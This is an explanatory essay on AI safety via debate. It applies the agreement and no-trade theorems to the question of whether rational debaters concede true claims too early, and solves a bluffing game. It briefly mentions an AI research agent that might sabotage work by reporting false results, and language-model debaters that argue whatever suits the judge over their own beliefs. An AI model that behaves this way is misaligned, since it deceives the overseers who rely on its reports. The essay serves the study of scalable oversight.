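# Do Rational AI Debaters Give Up True Claims Too Early?

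## The debate game and the worry about conceding

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. Proponents hope that each debater will expose the other's errors, so that the judge can reach a sound verdict on a question that would otherwise be too hard. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems more capable than their supervisors.

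Debate requires debaters to keep arguing while they still have something useful to tell the judge. Results from economics about how rational people should treat disagreement suggest that good reasoners might stop sooner. A debater that reasons well should take a well-informed opponent's objection as evidence that it is wrong, and may then see little point in continuing. If it concedes a claim that was true, the judge never hears the rest of the case for that claim.

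### How the game works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the simplest version of the debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "pick the agent who said the most useful true thing". Each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning, and the game is zero-sum because one agent wins exactly when the other loses.

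Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement could change the judge's mind. It doesn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport. So from the beginning, conceding has been the normal way for a debate to finish.

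Alice and Bob each attack the other's last point rather than list everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. Their debate therefore follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. Irving and colleagues compared this with Go, where the best first move depends on every possible continuation, yet one game between strong players is good evidence about who had the better position. By the same logic, a debater who changes its answer should lose. If Alice had answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, since Bali was enough to beat Alaska. Irving and colleagues granted that this is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn as they talk, but they had in mind the end of training, when both agents already use the best arguments they have.

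That end point is called an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. The whole proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this claim holds, both agents in every equilibrium try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

They supported the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some huge number. If her total is false, then her count for the lower or upper half of the range must be false too. Bob points to the bad half, Alice splits it again, and after enough rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, games of this kind let a judge with limited computing time settle any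 problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But if Bob gave up after the third split, Alice's false total would stand, even though a few more rounds would have exposed it.

The 2018 experiment was much smaller. Two programs, one honest and one lying, argued over which digit an image showed. They revealed single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that could not see the rest of the image. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the six came from a debate in which the liar had to name its false digit in advance. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. These results support the claim about lying and refuting, at least for digits. The experiment did not test conceding, because the researchers assigned the sides and neither program could drop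 its answer.

### Why debate still matters

Debate is still a live proposal. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count it among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, and they give a new set of rules under which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does best whatever the opponent does. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges moved from 41.3% accuracy on their prior beliefs to 57.61% after a debate. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, chose the training of honest systems through scalable oversight as the first focus of its alignment team. The fullest account of what debate would have to deliver comes from there too: Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, laid out the argument a developer would need. A safety case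 is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- Good play means correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
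- The error rate stays low during deployment, because training continues.
- The setting can absorb the errors that remain.

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind. Nobody has a reliable way to show that the debaters are not holding back winning strategies. The rules must also defeat obfuscated arguments, which *Debate update* describes as arguments with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The human judgments that the process ultimately relies on must also be good enough.

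A habit of conceding true claims would threaten the safety case in a way that depends on the scoring. If conceding loses reward that a debater could have won, the habit is a mistake that enough training should remove. If the scoring makes conceding the best move, the habit is part of the equilibrium, and more training will entrench it. The second case is more serious because training would show every sign of success.

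### Priors, posteriors and calibration

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing a certain piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

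Suppose Alice thinks her claim is 80% likely to be true, and Bob is twice as likely to press an objection if the claim is false as if it is true. When he presses it, her odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or about 67%. If he presses independent objections of the same strength in the next two rounds, her confidence falls to 50% and then 33%. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) uses the logarithmic form of this rule to track belief through a debate in which each independent piece of evidence adds its own shift to the starting point. Independence matters because Alice should not lower her confidence again if Bob's second objection merely repeats his first.

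A debater is calibrated if, of the claims to which it gives probability *p*, a fraction *p* are true. A debater can be calibrated without having any idea which claims are true. For example, if half the claims in a set are true, a debater that gives each one a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated.

### The argument in four premises

No single published work appears to state the worry in full. Its parts are in print separately, and put together they run as follows:

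1. The two debaters share a prior.
2. One of them is better informed about a disputed claim, and keeps disputing it.
3. That persistence is evidence against the claim.
4. A debater who now doubts the claim does best by conceding it.

So a rational debater will sometimes concede a claim that is true, and will do so because it reasons well.

The assumption of a shared prior comes from the training method. Irving and colleagues worried that a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob could not refute, so they proposed using the same network weights for both. Two copies of one network come about as close to sharing a prior as two agents can, though how close is a separate question. Assuming a shared prior makes it possible to apply the agreement theorem, by which rational agents with a common prior cannot knowingly keep assigning different probabilities to the same event. As *The Complexity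 of Agreement* stresses, this holds even if neither agent knows what kind of evidence the other's estimate is based on, so Bob's objection can change Alice's estimate even if she doesn't understand it.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, comes closest to connecting the theorem to debate. His framework generalises the theorem to many agents and many tasks, and he treats debate as the special case in which two agents must agree exactly. But he does not assume a common prior, and he studies how many messages the agents need to reach agreement. He draws no conclusion about whether a debater should concede.

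A reader's comment on *AI Safety via Debate*, a forum thread about the 2018 paper, shows how one of two identical copies could be better informed than the other. In this example, Alice is honest and calibrated but short of time, and her answer rests on many weak points. She will be overconfident about some of them and underconfident about others. Bob can pick half the points, think twice as long about each, and attack the one where she turns out to have been most overconfident. He then knows more than she does about that point, even though both run the same network. According to another comment in the thread, computation itself can create private information, because one debater may run a large calculation that the other cannot repeat. The commenter worried that such a debater could then lie about the result, which is a reason not to defer to it.

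Bob profits from Alice's defeat whether she is right or wrong. If he would dispute true and false claims with equal vigour, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is one, and his persistence should not change her confidence in her claim. His persistence is informative only if a false objection is harder to keep up than a sound one. That condition is very close to the central claim of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The worry therefore applies even to well-designed debates, because the better the game punishes dishonest objections, the more seriously a debater should take an objection that survives.

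The last premise, that doubt makes conceding the best move, does not hold in the 2018 game as written. An agent that maximises its probability of winning gains nothing by resigning while it still has a chance, and a debater who thinks its claim is only 10% likely to be true may still persuade the judge. Irving and colleagues expected losing debaters to behave like losing Go players, who start a large fight because a small chance of winning is better than none. They thought this could help if the losing debater searched for subtle arguments that might prove important, or do harm if it tried to mislead the judge.

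Debaters have a reason to concede only if the rules penalize it less than defeat. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay from the end of 2020, proposes such rules. The judge scores each turn: a debater gets 1 point for an apparently decisive rebuttal and 0 for conceding or for an unconvincing reply, and loses 2 points when the opponent defeats its argument. The rules were intended to make honest concession more attractive than dishonest defence. The author acknowledges that a debater unsure of its opponent's honesty may reasonably concede as soon as possible to avoid repeated 2-point losses. Debates that stop early also yield less training data about later stages, where debaters would learn to defeat dishonest objections. After a discussion in the comments, the author added in a later edit that the essay gave little argument for preferring this scoring to zero-sum scoring.

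### Conceding as a belief and as a move

In ordinary speech, "she conceded the point" can mean that she came to think it false or that she stopped contesting it. The argument must keep these meanings apart, because the agreement theorem and the first three premises are about beliefs, while the kind of concession that matters to the judge is a move in the game. A debater makes that move by ceasing to defend a claim or by accepting an objection to it, and only the scoring connects the move to what the debater believes.

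A debater can defend a claim it thinks is probably false, because doing so still offers some chance of winning. It can also concede a claim it is nearly certain of, because it expects the judge to side with the opponent. Under the scoring in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a reply is worth making only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be defeated in turn. Those odds depend on what the judge can follow as well as on what is true.

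*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured what language models believed about a set of questions before they debated them. When the models could choose a side, they tended to defend the position that suited the judge's described persona rather than the one they had reported believing. They were more persuasive when defending what they believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs did better in head-to-head comparisons of quality. A judge who inferred a model's belief from the position it defended, or from how well it argued, would therefore often be wrong.

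The choice between fully defending a claim and conceding it arises partly from rules that allow nothing in between, and other rules could give a debater in doubt more options. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance, provided it can defend the admission against an opponent who maintains that the question has an answer. For arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. If Alice's credence dropped from 80% to 50%, she could then report 50% without withdrawing the evidence.

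### What "too early" means

A concession isn't premature just because the claim turns out to be true, since a debater acting under uncertainty will give up some true claims even when it reasons well. If a calibrated debater drops each claim when its credence in that claim falls to 30%, about three of every ten claims it drops will be true. Defending all ten would keep those three, but the debater would also be arguing for seven false claims.

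A better test of whether a concession comes too early is whether it deprives the judge of evidence that further debate would have produced. In the vacation example, suppose Bob hears about the passport, gives the Bali trip a 30% chance of being possible, and concedes. If one more turn would have led him to the expedited service, he gave up too soon, because the judge chose Alaska without a fact that the debate could have supplied. If the service exists but neither debater could have discovered it, Bob has still dropped a true claim at the same credence, but he did not concede too early, because more debate would have added nothing.

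On this test, models that concede points may not harm the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told models to examine their disagreement together and either converge or isolate its crux. Non-expert models judging the results were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. However, the disagreeing models were told to cooperate, so the result may not apply to debaters who are trying to win.

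Counting how often models change their answers doesn't show whether they concede too early either. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, exam questions on which they disagreed. In 37% of cases, a copy changed its answer when it reconsidered without any information from the others. In 29.3% of the remaining cases, the copy switched to another copy's answer after seeing only what the others had chosen. Some of these switches corrected a mistake, some introduced one, and some replaced one wrong answer with another. To find out whether a particular concession came too early, an experimenter would have to continue the debate from where it stopped and see whether the judge's verdict improved.

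## Two forecasters and a bet: the agreement and no-trade theorems

The idea that a debater should lose confidence when a well-informed opponent keeps disagreeing comes from two results in economic theory. The agreement theorem is about forecasters who compare probabilities, and the no-trade theorem is about people who offer each other bets. Neither involves a judge or a prize for winning an argument, so it isn't obvious how much of either result carries over to debate.

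### Cells, priors and common knowledge

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, modelled knowledge by listing the ways the world might be. Each is called a state, and exactly one is the true state. A person's information partition divides the states into non-overlapping cells, and the person learns only which cell contains the true state. Suppose there are nine states and Alice's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. If the true state is 3, she knows that it is 1, 2 or 3 but can't tell which.

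An event is a set of states. It is true if it contains the true state, and a person knows it if it contains every state in their cell. In state 3, for example, Alice knows that the state is below 5.

A common prior is a single probability distribution over the states that both people held before receiving private information. Each person then works out a posterior for an event A from the cell they have learned:

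P(A | cell) = P(A and cell) ÷ P(cell)

If the nine states are equally likely and the true state is 3, Alice gives the event {3,4} a probability of 1/3, because one of the three states she considers possible is in it. Bob's cells are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}, so he gives the same event 1/2. They started from the same prior, so their probabilities differ only because they have learned different things. The game theorist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people's probabilities should never differ for any other reason, though Aumann allowed that hearty disagreements between people who respect each other might be evidence against this view.

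Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of the idea in 1967, and David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in 1969. Aumann's version makes the endless list of conditions easy to check. The check starts with the cell that Alice has learned, adds every cell of Bob's that overlaps it, then every cell of Alice's that overlaps the enlarged set, and so on until there are no more cells to add. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains the resulting set, M.

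Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, pictures an ant that can walk anywhere within a cell and jump between the two people's partitions at any state. M is the set of states the ant can reach. In the nine-state case, an ant that starts at 3 can walk to 4 along Bob's cell, to 5 and 6 along Alice's, to 7 and 8 along Bob's, and to 9 along Alice's, so M is the whole list. At state 3, Alice and Bob both know that the state is below 5, but this isn't common knowledge, because Bob thinks the state might be 4, in which case Alice would think it might be 5 or 6.

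An ant that enters a cell can reach all of it, so M is made up of whole cells of Alice's, and also of whole cells of Bob's. The proofs of both theorems depend on this.

### The agreement theorem

Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. He wrote that such people "cannot agree to disagree".

For the proof, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's probability for A is *a* and Bob's is *b*. Since M contains only states in which this is so, Alice's posterior must be *a* in every one of her cells inside M. For each such cell C,

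P(A and C) = *a* × P(C)

Adding these equations over all her cells in M gives

P(A and M) = *a* × P(M)

The same steps with Bob's cells give P(A and M) = *b* × P(M). Both *a* and *b* equal P(A and M) ÷ P(M), so *a* = *b*.

Aumann wrote that he published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place. Alice's number is the same in all her cells within M, so averaging it over M leaves it unchanged. The same is true of Bob's number, and because both averages are over the same M, the two numbers are equal.

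The theorem fails if each person merely knows the other's number. Aumann showed this with four equally likely states. Let Alice's cells be {1,2} and {3,4}, let Bob's be {1,2,3} and {4}, and take the event {1,4} with 1 as the true state. Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice knows Bob's number because his cell is the same in states 1 and 2. Bob knows hers because it is 1/2 in both of her cells. They knowingly disagree, though neither has made a mistake. But Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his number, because he thinks the state might be 3, and in that case she could not tell whether his number was 1/3 or 1.

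If Bob states his 1/3 aloud, the disagreement soon ends. Everyone can now rule out state 4, where he would have said 1. In state 3, Alice would respond by dropping to 0. When she stays at 1/2 instead, Bob can also rule out state 3 and moves up to 1/2.

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but the usual one-sentence statement of the theorem omits. For instance, the two people must commonly know which prior they share and that each updates it by conditioning on evidence. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if a debater even suspects that its opponent reasons badly.

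### Nine states and four statements

Debaters do not begin with common knowledge of each other's probabilities, so they would have to reach it by talking. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall their 1982 proof that when two people with a common prior take turns stating their probabilities for an event, the exchange always comes to an end with the two in agreement.

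In the nine-state example, the event is {3,4} and the true state is 3. Alice and Bob state only their probabilities, not their evidence, and each statement lets everyone rule out the states in which the speaker would have said something else. (Liang uses the same partitions with 1 as the true state and both people speaking at once, and the reasoning is much the same.)

| Speaker | Probability stated | States everyone can now rule out | States left |
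|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice | 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Bob learns nothing from Alice's opening 1/3, because she would say 1/3 with either {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and he already knew that she had one of those cells. So he says 1/2, and Alice learns that he has {1,2,3,4}. If she had {4,5,6}, she would now know that the state was 4, and she would say 1. She repeats 1/3 instead, so Bob infers that she has {1,2,3} and lowers his estimate to 1/3.

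Alice and Bob have agreed on 1/3, but the event is true, and Bob ended further from the truth than he began. He was still right to move on the evidence he had. He began with four possible states. The conversation takes him to 1/3 in states 1, 2 and 3, and to 1 in state 4. If a true event scores 1 and a false one scores 0, the average squared gap between his probability and the truth falls from 1/4 before the conversation to 1/6 after it. Talking to Alice leaves him worse off only in state 3.

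This is a small example of the worry about debate. Bob gives a true claim a higher probability than Alice does, then comes to doubt it because she sticks to her view. Alice is better informed, since her cell lies inside his, and her persistence is evidence here. Bob's confidence didn't change when she first announced 1/3, but it fell when she repeated 1/3 after hearing his probability.

But Alice's repetition is evidence only because she is sincere. Aumann assumed that people who tell each other their posteriors also trust each other. If Alice earned a reward for keeping Bob's number low, she would say 1/3 in state 4 too. Bob would then learn nothing from the repetition and should stay at 1/2. Similarly, a debater should learn nothing from an opponent's persistence if the opponent disputes true and false claims equally hard.

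Exchanges of this kind have to end because there are only so many states to rule out. Once neither person's statement eliminates anything further, each person's probability is the same throughout the remaining states. Both probabilities are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal. Liang shows that this takes fewer steps than the total number of Alice's and Bob's cells, which is six here. For approximate agreement, there is a limit that doesn't depend on the number of cells. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) report in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* that *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that two people need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) rounds to come within ε of each other, except with probability δ, however far apart they start. This limit doesn't cover how much computation each round takes.

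### Evidence that opinions leave behind

In the nine-state case, stating their opinions led Alice and Bob to the same answer as sharing all their evidence would have. The overlap of their cells is {1,2,3}, and the event has a probability of 1/3 there too. Exchanging opinions doesn't always lead to the answer that the combined evidence supports.

Suppose Alice and Bob each see one random bit and estimate the probability that the two bits match. Whatever bits they see, each thinks a match is 50% likely, and this agreement is common knowledge before either of them speaks. No matter how many times they tell each other "1/2", neither learns anything about the other's bit. But if Alice says "my bit is 1", Bob knows whether the bits match. Kong and Schoenebeck use nearly the same example, with coin flips, and call the result a false consensus.

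The difference lies in how the two pieces of evidence relate to the event. Kong and Schoenebeck distinguish two cases, following earlier work on prediction markets, in which people trade on forecasts:

- Pieces of evidence are *substitutes* if they are independent of each other once the outcome is fixed. Two witnesses who make unrelated errors are an example.
- They are *complements* if they are independent of each other when nobody knows the outcome. The two bits fit this description. Either alone is worthless, and together they are decisive.

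With substitutes, stating opinions is enough. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, Alice's evidence raises it to 4 to 1, or 80%, and Bob's separate evidence raises it to 2 to 1, or 67%. When Alice says "80%", Bob can work out the strength of her evidence and multiply it by his own to get 8 to 1, or about 89%. When he states that figure, Alice can reach it too. It is higher than either starting figure, so a rational exchange of opinions need not end in a compromise between the opening positions.

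Kong and Schoenebeck proved a more general version for approximate agreement and any number of people. They measured the value of a person's private evidence by how much it would reduce the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. With substitutes, the value of all the private evidence is never more than the sum of the separate values. So if each of two people has at most ε left to add, at most 2ε is missing from the public record. This fails for complements, because two pieces of evidence that have no value separately can have a lot of value together.

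Much of what debaters know is likely to be complementary. In the vacation example, knowing how long an expedited passport takes doesn't settle the question until someone also knows the departure date. If each debater has one of these facts, an early concession by either may remove half of an answer that neither could foresee. Kong and Schoenebeck note that traders in a prediction market who want the largest payment should reveal substitutes as early as possible and complements as late as possible. A debater with complementary evidence may therefore seem to have nothing to add for some time before it makes its most useful contribution.

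Complete stalls like the one with the bits are rare in a mathematical sense. A forum review named after the 1982 paper it discusses, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, illustrates this with dice. Two people each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether the numbers match. Both say 1/6, and neither learns anything from the other's answer. Suppose instead that the dice are very slightly unfair, with the chances of the six faces running from 16.4% to 17.0%. Each face then leads to a different probability of a match, so a person who says "17.0%" reveals the roll. Almost any small change to the prior has this effect. This helps little in practice, because the exchange depends on reading tenths of a percentage point. If people rounded to the nearest 5%, they would all say 15% and stall again.

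The same review gives an example of how shared evidence can cause trouble. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When one of them says so, the other's confidence rises to about 94%. Comparing notes would leave them at 90% if they had seen the same flip, and at about 99% if they had seen different ones. From the stated probabilities alone, they cannot tell whether they have two pieces of evidence or one piece counted twice. Two debaters trained on the same data would often have this problem.

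### A bet that both sides accept

Agreement about probabilities also limits what people can bet on. Let X be the amount Bob pays Alice, which depends on the state and is negative when Alice pays Bob. Suppose they share a prior, care only about expected money, and have common knowledge that each expects to gain.

The proof uses M again. The expected value of X is positive in each of Alice's cells inside M, so its average over those cells, weighted by their probabilities, is positive too. That average is the expected value of X over the whole of M. But the expected value of −X is positive in each of Bob's cells inside M, so by the same reasoning the expected value of X over M is negative. This is a contradiction, so no such bet exists. If Alice and Bob instead accept whenever they don't expect to lose, the expected value of X over M must be zero, and so must its expected value in each cell,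 which means they may bet but neither expects to gain.

Aumann's theorem follows as a special case. Suppose it were common knowledge that Alice gave an event a 70% chance and Bob gave it 40%. Bob could sell Alice, for 55 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, and each would expect to make 15 cents. No such bet can exist, so Alice and Bob cannot disagree in this way. The converse also holds when there are finitely many states. If two people's beliefs could not have come from any common prior, there is some bet that they would both knowingly accept.

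Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, give an example that shows what the word "knowingly" contributes. Their paper opens with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop, so call the two outcomes a good and a poor harvest. There is also a signal, numbered 1 to 5. Alice and Bob share this prior:

| Signal | Good harvest | Poor harvest |
|---|---|---|
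| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Alice can tell only whether the signal is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5}, and Bob can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2,3} or {4,5}. Under the proposed bet, Bob pays Alice a dollar if the harvest is good, and she pays him a dollar if it is poor.

Suppose the signal is 3. Alice knows only that it is in {3,4}, and she puts the chance of a good harvest at 2/3. Bob knows only that it is in {2,3}, and he puts the chance of a poor harvest at 2/3. If each considers only their own evidence, both accept the bet.

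A slightly more careful Alice asks what she can learn from Bob's acceptance. If the signal is 3, he puts the probability of a poor harvest at 2/3, and if the signal is 4, he puts it at 5/9. He would accept in both cases, so she learns nothing and accepts as well. Bob reasons the same way, so they go ahead even though each knows that the other wants the bet.

The bet loses its appeal only when Alice and Bob reason about each other's refusals. Bob would refuse with {1}, where he would win only one time in five. So if Alice had {1,2}, the bet could go ahead only at signal 2, where she would win one time in four, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse with {4,5}. So when Alice has {3,4}, the bet will go ahead only if the signal is 3, where the chances are even. Neither of them expects to gain anything, so if they are even slightly averse to risk, they turn it down.

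They could reach the same result by talking. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models two people with shared priors discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable, and shows that the discussion alone reveals enough to make it unacceptable. With Milgrom and Stokey's numbers, this takes two statements. Alice says she would accept, which rules out signal 5. Bob says he still would too, which he could say only if the signal were 2 or 3. Alice already knew it was 3 or 4, so she now knows it is 3 and no longer expects to gain.

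### Trade in general

Milgrom and Stokey's theorem covers any number of traders and goods, and its conditions do not include a common prior in the full sense. They assumed that:

- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- Before anyone receives private information, the traders have already made every worthwhile trade that depends on the outcomes that matter to them. No further trade of that kind could help one of them without hurting another.
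- The traders agree on how to read the signals. For any given outcome, they assign the same probability to each signal, even if they disagree about how likely the outcome is.
- Once the private information has arrived, it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone finds it at least as good as not trading.

Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between the proposed trade and no trade. If all of them dislike risk, the only proposal that meets the conditions is to trade nothing.

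The proof again uses M. Suppose one trader strictly preferred the trade. Before any signals arrived, the traders could all have signed a contract to carry out the trade if the state was in M and otherwise do nothing. M consists of complete cells for every trader, so nobody would expect to lose by signing and one trader would expect to gain. This contract depends on the signals as well as the outcomes, but averaging over the signals gives a contract that depends only on the outcomes and that risk-averse traders like at least as well. That contradicts the assumption that they had already made every worthwhile trade.

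The second condition excludes ordinary reasons for trading. For example, a farmer may rationally sell grain in advance to guard against a fall in price, even to a buyer who knows more. Without such motives, the only reason to trade is the hope of a good bet, and the other side's willingness to take it is a bad sign. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

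### From bets to debates

A debate resembles such a bet in some ways. Only one side can win the prize, and each side's willingness to continue may reveal something about its evidence. If two debaters share a prior, it can't be common knowledge that each gives itself a better than even chance of winning. But several conclusions one might draw about conceding go beyond what Aumann or Milgrom and Stokey proved.

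Two rational people can agree on a probability that favors the wrong answer. Alice and Bob settled on 1/3 for a true event, and with more evidence they could both be confident and wrong. If two witnesses lead them to agree on 89%, the claim will still be false about one time in nine. The theorem guarantees that they agree, and if their prior is sound, their shared probability is calibrated. That helps a judge who has to decide a single case, but it doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

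The less-informed person also should not simply adopt the other's view. Bob could do that in the nine-state case because Alice knew everything he knew. In a debate, the better-informed side has more reliable evidence about the claim, but that evidence may not include what the other side knows. Suppose a claim starts at even odds. Alice has modest evidence for it, which takes her to 3 to 1, or 75%. Bob has separate and stronger evidence against it, which takes him to 1 to 9, or 10%. Together their evidence supports odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, so Alice should lower her probability a lot, but Bob should also raise his. If Alice defers to Bob completely and withdraws without saying what she knows, both end at 10%, and neither Bob nor the judge learns her evidence. Alice should lower her probability because Bob is more reliable, but she should still share her evidence.

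Finally, the no-trade theorem applies to people who can decline a bet and keep what they have. A debater who declines to go on usually loses. Suppose the winner of a debate gets 1 and the loser gets −1, and that a debater has a probability *p* of winning if it continues. Its expected payoff from continuing is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

Someone offered this as a bet would get zero by declining, so they would accept only if *p* were above 1/2. If conceding counts as losing, as in the 2018 game, a debater gets −1 for conceding and so does better to continue whenever *p* is above zero.

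## A debater facing a better-informed challenger: what conceding costs

The rules of a debate could set the penalty for giving up anywhere from nothing, as when someone declines a bet, to a full loss, as in the 2018 game. A game about a single disputed claim is simple enough to solve exactly, and the solution shows how much this penalty matters.

### One claim and two signals

Alice defends a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and Bob may challenge it. Each has investigated it privately and received a signal of "true" or "false". Alice's signal is right 70% of the time and Bob's 90%, and their errors are independent. Both know these figures, but each sees only their own signal, and Alice's is "true".

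Before Bob does anything, Alice's credence in the claim is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Suppose Bob challenges a claim only when his own signal reads "false". That happens 10% of the time when the claim is true and 90% of the time when it is false, so his challenge divides her odds by nine:

7/3 × 1/9 = 7/27

Her credence falls to 7/34, or about 21%, before she has heard any argument.

If the rules assign Bob to dispute the claim regardless of his signal, his challenge isn't evidence for or against it, so Alice stays at 70%.

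She may not know which kind of opponent she faces. If she thinks there is a probability *a* that Bob had no choice, her odds after the challenge are

7 × (0.1 + 0.9*a*) to 3 × (0.9 + 0.1*a*)

With *a* at one half, Alice's credence is still 57%. It falls to 50% when *a* is one third. So if Alice is less than two-thirds sure that Bob challenged her by choice, she should still think the claim is probably true.

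### The price of giving in

Let *c* be the amount Alice pays Bob if she concedes. If she defends the claim instead, they debate it to the end and the judge rules correctly.

| What happens | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bob stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Bob challenges, Alice concedes | −*c* | +*c* |
| Bob challenges, Alice defends a true claim | +1 | −1 |
| Bob challenges, Alice defends a false claim | −1 | +1 |

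With credence *p*, Alice expects 2*p* − 1 from defending and −*c* from conceding. She should concede when *p* is below (1 − *c*)/2.

If *c* is zero, Alice concedes, because with a credence of 21% she would expect to lose 0.59 by defending and loses nothing by conceding. Bob gains nothing from his better information, as the no-trade theorem predicts for people who are free to decline a bet. He also has no reason to bluff by challenging a claim when his own signal reads "true", because he would gain nothing if Alice conceded and would probably lose if she defended. About 21% of the claims she concedes are true, as her credence implies.

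At *c* = 0.2, Bob can benefit from bluffing. If Alice conceded to every challenge, he would gain 0.2 each time, so he would challenge everything. His challenges would then carry no information, so Alice's credence would return to 70% and she would do better to defend. But if she always defended, Bob would stop bluffing, her credence after a challenge would return to 21%, and she would do better to concede. As in poker, the only stable outcome is for both to vary what they do.

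Bob has to bluff just often enough to leave Alice indifferent, which at this price means a credence of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If he bluffs with probability *b* when his signal reads "true", then

7 × (0.1 + 0.9*b*) ÷ [3 × (0.9 + 0.1*b*)] = 2/3

and *b* is about 18%.

Alice in turn has to concede just often enough for a bluff to break even. When Bob's signal reads "true", there is a 34% chance that hers reads "false". She would then think even less of the claim and would always concede. In the other 66% of cases she has a "true" signal and concedes with probability *q*. If she defends, Bob loses 0.91 on average, because two "true" signals make the claim about 95% likely. So

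0.34 × 0.2 + 0.66 × [0.2*q* − 0.91 × (1 − *q*)] = 0

and *q* is about 73%. (If Bob could see that Alice's signal reads "true", the first term would vanish and the figure would be 82%.) Of the claims that she concedes with a "true" signal, 40% are true.

The same two equations give the results for other prices. The last column covers only the true claims for which Alice's signal is "true".

| *c* | Bob bluffs | Alice concedes | Conceded claims that are true | True claims that Alice gives up |
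|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 21% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 85% | 45% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 73% | 40% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 62% | 35% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 7% | 54% | 30% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 46% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.6 or more | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |

With a penalty for conceding of *c* = 0.1, Alice gives up nearly three times as many true claims as she does with no penalty. As the penalty shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the share of true claims she gives up approaches 40%. This happens because Bob bluffs. When the penalty is small, Alice fights only if she is close to 50% sure of her claim, so Bob can bluff often before she resists. He loses his motive to bluff only when the penalty is exactly zero.

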